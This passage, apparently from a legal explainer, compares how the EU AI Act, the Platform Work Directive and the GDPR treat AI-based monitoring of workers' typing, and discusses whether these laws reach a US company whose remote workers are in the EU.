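| Labels slow typists frustrated using a manager's fixed rule | Probably not banned, because the rule isn't AI | Banned | Allowed with notice and probably a risk assessment |
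| Infers education level from typing rhythm with AI | Not banned; high-risk if used to allocate work by personal traits | Not banned by Article 7 | Allowed with notice and probably a risk assessment |
| Checks that the right worker is logged in | Not banned | Allowed if it compares only that worker's own samples | Allowed with notice; extra protection as sensitive data |

An American company with remote workers in the EU may have to follow EU law. The Platform Work Directive applies to platform work done in the EU, even if the company's servers and managers are in Texas. The GDPR likewise covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. It is less clear whether the AI Act would apply. The Act covers a company outside the EU if its system's output is used in the EU, and the company might argue that a score read only by a manager in Texas isn't used there. A worker in Milan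 whose shifts depend on that score would have a good argument that it is, because the score affects work done in Milan.
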